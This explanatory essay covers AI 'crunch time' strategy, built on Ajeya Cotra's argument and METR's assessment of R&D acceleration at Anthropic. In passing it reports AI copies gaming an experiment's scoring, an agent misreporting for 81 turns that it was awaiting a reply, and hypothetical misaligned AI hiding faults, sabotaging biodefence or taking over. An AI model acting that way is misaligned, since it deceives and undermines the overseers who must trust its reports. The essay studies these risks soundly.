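# What advanced AI will do badly, and what to prepare now because of it

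## The argument for preparing around what later AI will do badly

Companies that build artificial intelligence expect their systems to do a growing share of AI research. Many people who study the field think this could lead to an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. A society going through one would face many problems in a short time, including AI systems that pursue aims their developers never intended, new biological weapons, attacks on the software that runs power grids, and people who use AI to seize power. It would also have an enormous supply of new AI labour to work on them. Anyone who wants to prepare therefore has to decide what to do now and what to leave to far more capable AI systems later.

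Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI research and strategy since 2018, has proposed, roughly, that people should spend the time before the explosion on whatever AI will be worst placed to supply during it. She made the proposal in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025 and released in February 2026. She was then advising Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and has since moved to METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own.

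### The companies' plan, and its uneven tools

Cotra starts from the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which AI systems take a growing part in making later AI systems safe. Newer documents support her account. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company already has an automated "research intern", which handles well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, and that it aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI argues that such a system could also research alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, but concedes that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that is aligned and fully able to improve itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls it plausible that AI could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers as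 soon as early 2027.

Cotra uses "crunch time" for the period when this plan would have to work, when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research but is not yet too powerful to control. She thinks it might last only about twelve months by default, and she would much rather the world stretched it to ten years or more. In the interview, she guessed that AI would beat the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s, but that date may already be too late. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she wrote in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, because forecasts she had made in January were starting to come true.

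If crunch time arrives in a usable form, the same AI labour that improves AI could go into vaccines, software repair and alignment research. Cotra finds this less absurd than it sounds, and compares it to cars, which helped the police as well as criminals. She worries most that the companies will not follow through. She suggested that a company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety, because its competitors are close behind. Wiblin adds in his written summary of the episode that no company has committed to a figure.

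There is some evidence that AI can do part of the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a small version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than its supervisor. A weak model taught a stronger one, and the aim was to bring the stronger model as close as possible to its best performance. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that best performance in seven days. The nine copies reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

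Anthropic had picked a problem with a single objective score, though, which most alignment problems lack. The best method the copies found closed 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks they had not seen, but only 47% on coding tasks, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on a production model. Some copies tried to game the scoring. Anthropic's later piece, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports early signs that automated alignment training "could become practical in the near term", but cautions that its tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use.

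People in the field call this unevenness "jagged capabilities". AI systems are far above human level in some tasks and below it in others that seem similar or easier. Cotra's friends who do machine-learning research get help from AI all day. She gets much less help with her own work, which involves writing emails, weighing grants and doing what she calls "weird thinking". She expects AI to be less helpful the further work is from machine learning and software engineering, and she names moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design as areas where it may not be very good when people need it.

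### What Cotra would have people do first

When Wiblin asked what has to happen before crunch time, Cotra suggested that planners ask what the AIs of that time would be "most comparatively disadvantaged in". She assumed that those AIs will have large advantages over people today. They will understand the situation much better because they won't have to forecast it, and they will think and move faster. A strategy memo written now about the details of crunch time will probably be much worse than what those systems can produce in an afternoon.

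Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people can contribute now by doing work that inherently has a long lead time, meaning the time from starting a preparation to having it ready for use. One of her examples is stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, which takes years, and AI may become good at the dangerous parts of biology before it is much help with factories. Her other example is a treaty in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down somewhat and use the computing power for protective work instead. AI might be excellent at drafting the terms, but Cotra thinks the idea needs to circulate for years before anybody in power would think to ask for a draft.

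### Why not leave everything except alignment?

A natural objection is that nearly all of this preparation can wait. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, raise this objection to their own argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, turns out to be misaligned, it will take over and preparations for other problems will have been wasted. If it turns out to be aligned, it can solve those problems better than people could. On this view, alignment is the only thing worth working on today.

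MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a bigger effort to search for drug candidates by hand helps only until that AI arrives, after which the AI's work far exceeds it. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to build up expertise. Many writers call this kind of delay "punting", and *Which questions can't we punt* similarly argues that what can wait generally should, perhaps with a low-effort first attempt in case that judgement is wrong.

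Their disagreement is about the time before aligned superintelligence exists. Someone could use moderately capable AI to take control of a country or an AI company. The superintelligence that came afterwards would then answer to that person, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. Some opportunities to act also close before superintelligence could help anyone use them. These two problems seem enough to refute the claim that everything except alignment can wait. They do not show that any particular preparation is worthwhile, because it would also have to achieve something that later work could not.

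Cotra raises a further difficulty for the objection. Wiblin had suggested to her that alignment is the worst problem to give a possibly misaligned AI, and that its help with other problems would be easier to trust. She disagreed, because an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do biodefence badly too. So people can leave the other problems to AI only if it is very capable and they have good grounds for relying on its work.

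### Comparative disadvantage, with numbers

Later AI has a comparative disadvantage in the areas where its lead over present human work is smallest, or where it has no lead. The argument can apply to an area even if AI is not bad at it in the ordinary sense.

A team of engineers has one free year before crunch time, which it can spend either reviewing code for security holes or managing the construction of warehouses for protective equipment. Later AI is better than the team at both. In one year of crunch time, it can do 1,000 times as much code review as the team can in a year, but only 3 times as much construction management.

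If we count the team's yearly output as one unit, a year of reviewing code raises the world's total code review from 1,000 units to 1,001. That is a gain of 0.1%, which the AI could have produced in under nine hours. If the team spends the year building instead, total construction rises from 3 units to 4, a gain of a third. The AI would have needed four months to match that, which is a large part of a crunch time that lasts only twelve months.

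The logic comes from the economics of trade, where a country can gain by trading with a partner that makes everything more efficiently, because the gain depends on what each side gives up. If an AI is 1,000 times as productive as the present team at code review and 3 times as productive at construction, and can switch its effort between the two, it gives up about 333 units of code review (1,000 divided by 3) for each unit of construction. The team gives up only one, so it should do the construction and leave the code review to the AI.

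The example assumes that a unit of each task is equally useful, but fixing a hole in a hospital's software may matter more than building another warehouse. It leaves out the attacks that the team's code review would prevent before crunch time. It also assumes that the warehouses will be standing, and will hold the right things, when somebody needs them. A planner therefore can't just rank tasks by how badly AI will do them, since a task like running a village choir may resist automation for a very long time without doing much to prepare for anything.

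### Where a figure as low as 3 could come from

The example assumed that AI would do only 3 times the team's work in construction. In a real case, the planner would need to know why the figure is so low, because the reason affects how long it will hold and what to do about it.

The AI may lack the ability. Cotra expects AI to be much better at tasks where success shows quickly, such as writing code that runs, because developers can train on that signal. Readers can also judge a white paper soon after it is written, so she expects AI to become good at proposing plans. It is much harder to train an AI to manage the thousands of people and robots who carry out a plan over a year. But this gap may close, because AI in crunch time is by definition good at AI research. Cotra suggests pointing it at the missing skills, which might turn the 3 into 300 within months.

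The warehouses could also be slow to build even if the AI were a superb construction manager, because concrete has to cure and suppliers have to deliver. A better model would not speed that up much. In diplomacy, AI could find terms that suit both the United States and China, but Cotra thinks people from the two countries would probably still have to meet, talk and ratify. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to human learning and to terms of office, which last for years whatever the state of technology. Even in pure theory, if a problem takes four insights and each builds on the last, a hundred AIs working in parallel still have to find them in order.

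People may also be unable to get, use or trust a capable AI that already exists. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company with a big lead might keep its best models to itself. It might also charge more than outsiders can pay, because it could use the same chips to train the next model. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models in 2025, and leaders may ignore correct advice that they dislike. Trust is a harder problem. If nobody knows whether the AI is aligned, people can check everything it does and lose much of its speed, or they can stop checking and perhaps give it the power to take over.

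If AI will lack the ability to do some work, people have a reason to do it themselves now, or to collect the data and tests that would help train AI to do it. If the problem is delay, they have a reason to start early. If the problem is access, the most useful preparation might be a contract with an AI company or a change to procurement rules, and the team would do better to spend some of its year on that than on another warehouse. A single project can easily have all three problems at once, and solving only one may then achieve very little.

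A planner who accepts Cotra's argument therefore has to settle first how long crunch time will last and what kind of AI to expect in it, because these determine what counts as too slow. The planner then has to forecast which abilities will lag, check those forecasts against the systems of 2026, and estimate how long each weakness will last and how much delay would remain without it. After that, the planner can choose which stockpiles, agreements and access arrangements to start, and how much effort to hold back for later AI.

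## Choose the period and the AI systems to plan for

Anyone who asks what AI will lack has to say which AI they mean, and when. The warehouse example assumed that later AI would do 3 times the present team's work in construction, but nobody can estimate that figure for AI in general. An AI that is good only at improving other AIs would add almost nothing to construction. One that outperforms every expert at computer work could draw up the plans and bargain with suppliers, but people would still have to pour the concrete. If AI also ran robots and the factories that make them, the figure might rise far above 3. The date matters too, because a system that exists in one company's data centre may take years to reach a health ministry.

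### Which AI?

Cotra described to 80,000 Hours an unlucky case in which AI automates AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, but does little else well. It might be good only at making the next generation learn from less data, and not even at safety research, even though that resembles AI R&D. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system could hardly take over or invent a weapon. Cotra replied that it could still find, almost by blind search, a training method that quickly produces a general superintelligence. People would have had months of warning and no AI that could help them with vaccines or treaties. A planner who expects this case should leave very little for later AI to do.

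Cotra expects a much broader AI in the early 2030s, one that beats the best experts at remote computer work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calls this "top-human-expert-dominating AI". It would be better at remote virology than the best virologists, and likewise in every other field. By definition it would have no weak areas in computer work, so the planner should look instead for work that needs hands, physical presence or somebody's consent.

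Cotra thinks that AI could go from there to controlling robots within a year or two, perhaps by having human workers build the first ones. It could then run and repair the factories that make its chips, and gather the raw materials they need. She is very unsure how hard this will be. If she is right, AI might stay weak at physical work for only a year or two after it overtakes people at computer work, though that could still cover all of crunch time.

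AI may also go through a stage in which it is brilliant but inexperienced. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, raised this possibility in a July interview (Wiblin, 2026). He compared a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but shouldn't be put in charge of Apple. Ord guessed that reaching senior-level skill might take between six months and 20 years longer, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. Such an AI might do extremely well on intelligence tests, but it would not meet Greenblatt's definition.

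### What has to be true of crunch time

AI labour can do the protective work Cotra hopes for only if people notice that crunch time is coming and it lasts at least six months to a year, even without anyone slowing it down. The AIs of that time also have to be good at more than AI R&D while people can still control them.

The plan fails if AI passes some threshold and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks. Cotra thinks people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. Comparative disadvantage would then be a poor guide to what to do today, because there would be no period in which AI did the rest of the work under human direction. Only preparations that were already finished could help, and stockpiled masks may not be much use against a hostile superintelligence.

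Even the slower case that Cotra treats as the default is very fast. She thinks the AI progress that people would otherwise expect over 10, 20 or 30 years might happen in a year or two, or in six months. At a rate of ten years of progress per calendar year, a warehouse that takes 18 months to build would open after 15 years' worth of progress, and the threats its designers had in mind might no longer be the important ones.

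Noticing in time is hard because companies usually publish test scores when they release a model, and a company could use a stronger model internally for months before that. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal scores every three months. She would also like to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, since having people approve everything limits how fast progress can go. The clearest sign would be a company finding new insights faster than before, but she expects this to come late.

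*Which questions can't we punt*, which is about research on AI strategy, defines the period differently. Its "early period" ends a month or two after the capacity for such research reaches 100 times today's, to give the new capacity time to produce something. Its rough guess is that this will happen in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

This definition is based on when AI will help researchers, whereas Cotra's is based on when AI progress speeds up. Those dates could be far apart. If AI learns to do strategic research late, much of the intelligence explosion could be over before the early period ends. And a hundredfold increase in strategic research wouldn't give a vaccine maker another factory, so a planner needs a separate estimate of when AI will help with the work in question.

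### Has it started?

The best evidence so far on whether crunch time has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work. METR's researchers reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the true figure at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

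The central estimate comes from an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test results. METR, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, says scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

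I would be wrong to treat the factor of two as settled.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, as Lorica notes, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

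Anthropic recently estimated a lower acceleration, 1.7 times, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Somebody watching only the public models would have seen less of the acceleration, which is what worried Cotra.

People still direct most of the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's figure for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. A speed-up near 2 times would therefore require AI to help substantially with work that people lead, which fits METR's finding that staff mostly use AI as an assistant. OpenAI's "research intern"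 also works under human direction.

Some larger estimates are for individual employees rather than the whole company. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Earlier, in July, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that a researcher's output has more than doubled. This too is an estimate for individual researchers, who still have to compete for computing power to run their experiments.

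Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. METR itself saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

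A doubled pace of research need not lead to an explosion. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to build. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many generations would fit into two years. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, every one takes 12 months and there is no explosion. One year of faster progress can't show which case is closer to the truth. But it would be a mistake to wait for full automation before calling it crunch time. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it, and this now seems to be happening.

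### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an early intelligence explosion. In a July interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for full automation of AI R&D. He points out that people have often predicted that deep learning would soon stall, and that researchers got past each named barrier within a couple of years. The strongest remaining candidate for such a barrier is AI's need for huge amounts of data. Kokotajlo thinks this matters less in AI research, where developers can generate the data, which is a reason to expect AI R&D to be automated before much other work.

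Ord's median of 2038 is for a different event, the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He told Wiblin that an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible, and that he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months. His date and Kokotajlo's are ten years apart partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events.

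In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues against planning around a single date. He gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from then. Kokotajlo's forecast at that time was also broad. His most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A minister who heard that median as "four years" would probably think of three to five years and overlook most of the range Kokotajlo considered plausible.

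Ord adds that if transformative AI arrives as late as 2035, there may be different leading companies, another kind of AI and very different relations between the United States and China. Preparations that depend on today's officials or models would then lose value, while a new research field or organisation would have had time to grow. He doesn't think planners can wait for the uncertainty to go away, because it will probably last until transformative AI arrives.

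Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that progress in a laboratory would change the world so quickly. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan distinguishes four stages: better models, products built with them, early use, and the reorganisation of work around them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric ones gained little at first, and it took about 40 years to develop factory layouts that made good use of electricity.

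Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but he thinks companies could mean very different things by it, from an AI that tries many small changes to a model and keeps those that work to one that replaces the creativity of all the world's AI researchers. He denies that the first would bring humanlike AI, superintelligence or rapid economic change, but he allows that a future discontinuity could invalidate his framework. His argument is strongest for preparations that rely on hospitals or ministries changing how they work. It is weaker as reassurance about dangers inside an AI company, where a misaligned system could cause harm without being widely adopted.

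Cotra, who leans towards the faster view, thinks each side has a ready explanation for why the other is wrong. Those who expect slow change point out that electricity and computers didn't raise growth above about 2% a year, and they assume that any story of rapid change has left out some bottlenecks. Those who expect fast change point to thousands of years of accelerating growth, and they think the bottlenecks people name would lower peak growth but leave it very high. Better measurements of how much AI speeds up real work might reduce the disagreement, but so far they come mostly from software and AI research.

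### Making the period longer

The length of crunch time also depends on how much AI labour goes into making better AI. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that almost all of it might by default, and that none would in a complete stop, but that governments and companies could choose any share in between. She would rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years and then jump, partly because slightly more capable AI might be much better at biodefence while still being controllable.

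Kokotajlo's team has written a detailed scenario with a similar aim, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to verify that both comply. AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team thinks verification is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Kokotajlo wants the extra years because a misaligned AI could hide its faults, so developers may have to stop and redo their work several times.

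Computing power would keep accumulating during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, companies could race with 10 or even 100 times as much as they had before. *Plan A* would therefore have countries destroy the data centres they built after the deal. Ord prefers a moratorium that ends only if society finds a compelling case for lifting it, though he accepts that many developers might stop just below the limit, ready to race.

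The team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026, while METR was still measuring the acceleration at his company. A planner can support a slowdown, but choosing preparations that work only if one happens would be risky.

The table assumes that work starts at the end of 2026 and that later AI doesn't shorten it. Cotra's row uses her October 2025 forecast, which may already give too late a date.

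| View | Takes one year | Takes three years | Takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Probably ready before AI fully automates AI R&D | Probably ready only after that | About a one in four chance of being ready before AI matches top experts |
| Cotra | Ready well before AI beats top experts at remote work | Probably ready before then, with little time to spare | Probably too late for crunch time |
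| Ord | Very likely ready before transformative AI | Very likely ready before then | Slightly more likely than not to be ready before then |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Ready while most organisations are still adapting | The same | Probably still the same |
| *Plan A* succeeds | Ready before the pause | Ready before the pause | Ready about four years before superintelligence |

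## Predict which abilities will lag

After choosing a period, a planner has to guess what AI will do badly then. Today's failures are a poor guide on their own, since developers often fix a weakness within a year or two. Knowing why an ability lags is more helpful, because AI will probably also struggle with other tasks affected by the same cause. Six causes explain most of the weak areas that researchers expect.

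### Success that is slow or costly to recognise

Developers give a language model many of its skills through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can test code in seconds, so developers can collect thousands of scores for coding tasks in an afternoon. But each score for a one-year plan takes a year to collect and is affected by luck.

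The AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score follows real quality closely, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones of equal size is a puzzle with all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve works on puzzles like this by making and checking many guesses. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

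Anybody can recommend a new diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the advice was good for most people. Pandemic plans and civil service reforms have the same problem, and a government can't try a thousand versions of either.

Wei supports his law by pointing out that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, which are easy to check. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular. The record therefore shows that AI does well on tasks whose success people or machines can recognise quickly, cheaply and reliably. It shows much less about how badly AI does on harder-to-check tasks, and some skills that a model learns from code may carry over to those tasks. The law is a good rule of thumb, but nobody has measured it precisely enough to forecast from it.

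People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a program. For a one-year plan, a developer might build a simulation or score an early sign of success, such as whether suppliers signed within a month. But the early sign has to predict the final result, or the AI will learn to sign suppliers who never deliver.

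### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Models first learn from recorded text, images and code. The public record contains a great deal of code but very few accounts of how a foundation chose between two grants. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a future in which AI is extremely good at mathematics and some kinds of manufacturing but still can't do her colleagues' jobs, because the training data contained so little of that work.

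Some knowledge was never recorded. A factory operator may know from the sound of a pump that a seal is about to fail, but never have described the sound to anyone. People keep other knowledge to themselves. Wei, in *What's left for humans?*, expects closely guarded knowledge to protect some human work for a long time, including in matchmaking, expensive property and venture capital. The same would apply to a diplomat who knows what a foreign minister will accept in private.

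An AI may also lack ordinary working information. Steve Newman's *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, in Second Thoughts, quotes a comparison of an AI agent to a personal assistant on their first day, who isn't much use until they know their employer's preferences. This can be easy to fix. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed insufficient context and tools for the internal work its AI still couldn't do, and responded by putting more of the company's work into shared documents.

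Recording more work would help where knowledge is unwritten, and getting permission to use existing records would help where they are private. An AI that could learn from fewer examples would also need fewer records. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* points out that people learn to drive in a few dozen hours. A model can also practise on examples it generates itself if the task is checkable, so having few records matters most when the work is also hard to check.

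### Work that few customers pay for

An AI may be bad at something mainly because no company has tried very hard to improve it. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) suspected in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that this was true of hearing and speech. The start-up Sesame AI had made voice models far better than those of the largest AI companies, which suggests that the large companies had other priorities. Khoja and Hiscott thought known methods, better recordings and shorter delays might close much of the gap.

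Wiblin told Cotra that AI companies seem to work harder on coding and AI research than on anything else. Treaty verification has a handful of possible customers, and moral philosophy has hardly any. Government or foundation funding would make up for this weak demand. But weak demand alone isn't a strong reason to expect a large gap, because general improvements in models often raise skills that nobody paid to improve.

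### Long tasks in which errors accumulate

An AI can be very reliable at each step and still fail at a long task. Suppose every step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the whole attempt. The chance of completing 100 steps is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance falls below half at 69 steps, and for 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000.

People also make mistakes, but they notice and correct many of them. If the AI corrects half its errors before they do any damage, its chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1% to 0.5%. If it corrects 90%, the chance falls to 0.1%, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and corrected none.

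| Share of errors corrected in time | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An AI that learned to correct 90% of its errors could therefore attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, even if it made mistakes as often as before. A planner who assumes that AI will never manage year-long projects because small errors multiply is relying on the top row of the table.

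It is harder to establish how often agents correct themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by systems of several AI agents working together. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out any in which an agent made an error, fixed it and finished the task. The researchers also used an AI model, Claude, to read and label the runs.

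In the study's opening example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent could have recovered easily by checking whom it had written to, but somebody would still have had to restore the account's name, and some actions, such as payments, may be impossible to reverse. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent was following a faulty plan or policy and would have followed it again.

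The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same at every step. Ord proposed something similar for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the risk is constant, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time. Researchers call these lengths time horizons and measure them by how long a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, a wider gap than constant risk predicts. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, which would mean that agents complete very long tasks more often than constant risk predicts.

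*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon data, which give success rates by task length, can't establish that an AI's risk of failing falls as it works on a task. Suppose an AI always succeeds on half of all tasks, and on the other half has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. It will succeed on 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of three-hour tasks. Its risk of failing seems to drop from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, although the risk is constant within every task.

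Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. For five leading models in an older METR release, Zhao found evidence against a falling risk, under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Extending a curve from tasks of a few hours to year-long projects is therefore mostly guesswork.

Long tasks are hardest for AI when it also takes a long time to tell whether they have succeeded. A broken program usually crashes, but a bad strategy may look fine for a year. Frequent tests and reversible actions would remove much of the difficulty. Cotra thinks people can build systems that catch an AI's terrible mistakes in software or manufacturing, but that in grantmaking people would still have to catch them themselves.

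### Learning on the job

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, when they release it. The model can still use the text in front of it and any notes it can look up, but it won't improve over a year of work the way a new employee would. Henning's *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

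*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-5 at zero for storing long-term memories. The paper argues that developers hide this weakness by feeding models very long documents, which is expensive and doesn't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The weakness matters most in jobs where a clever newcomer is of little use, such as running a ministry or maintaining a difficult relationship with another government.

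This arguably matters less for an AI than for a person, because an AI can read the whole file on a project in minutes, and a new model with more recent training may be released every few months. But the file can't contain what nobody thought to write down or, as Ord pointed out, what hasn't happened yet.

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary research and engineering would probably close every other gap on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. They expected this one to need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. It might be an add-on that keeps adjusting a model's weights as the model works. Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, so this may be the hardest of the six causes to forecast.

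### Hands and places

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could play draughts or pass intelligence tests more easily than they could see and move like a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them effortlessly and badly underestimate how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and it feels hard because people aren't very good at it.

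The other causes also apply to physical work. There is far less recorded data about touch and force than about language, and a robot that practises on real objects has to wait for them to fall, dry or break. Wei thinks slow iteration is why progress in the physical world has lagged so far behind progress on computers.

He nevertheless calls the gap in robotics temporary. Most objects suit human hands, which engineers have found hard to copy, but machines already outperform people on production lines built for machines. Cotra thinks robotics is advancing quickly for the same reasons as language models, including larger models and more data to imitate. Better robots would narrow the gap, and so would workplaces that suit them. An AI could also direct human workers through a headset, so that they wouldn't need expertise of their own. The lack of capable robots would then matter mainly where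 there weren't enough people, or where the work took skill that instructions couldn't supply.

### From safety experiments to running a factory

Cotra's prediction that AI's performance will fall with distance from machine-learning research and software engineering follows naturally from these causes. Software has tests, a vast public record and paying customers, its changes can be undone, and writing it takes no physical work. But distance only roughly reflects these causes. A mathematical proof has little to do with running a website, yet it is easy to check once written in a formal language. It is hard to check whether someone has chosen the right machine-learning experiment to run, even though that choice is part of the field.

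Machine-learning safety experiments should lag least. Cotra has friends in safety who already get a lot of help from AI. In March 2026, Africa, who works on alignment, expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified experimental work within 6 to 12 months. He meant tasks such as implementing a published method or running a standard set of tests on a new model. He was less sure about experiments where the researcher has to decide what to try. AI might partly make up for weak intuition by running many cheap experiments, but a team can still find out late that it chose the wrong measure.

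The prospects for conceptual alignment research look much worse. This work includes defining AI deception precisely enough that a test would measure the right thing. An AI can propose 20 definitions in a minute, but no quick check shows which one captures the danger. Africa guessed that AI might double the speed of this work and expected no larger change within 18 months. He admits the quantitative evidence is thin. He also allows that an AI might develop research taste by searching through many possibilities, or that somebody might find a fast way to get testable predictions from a definition. Either could suddenly make his forecast wrong.

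AI may lag in moral philosophy even though there is plenty to read and the work requires no physical skill or years of experience. Philosophers don't agree on the answers, so developers won't have an answer key to train on until someone settles the questions. A developer could instead reward an AI for arguments that philosophers rate highly, but it might learn to persuade them without being right. AI could still be useful for finding contradictions and counterexamples, which are easier to check.

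AI can quickly check some parts of policy design, such as whether a draft law contradicts an existing one or what a subsidy would cost. Finding out whether the policy works is much harder, because that may take years and other things will change in the meantime. Advisers also need to know which officials would quietly block the policy.

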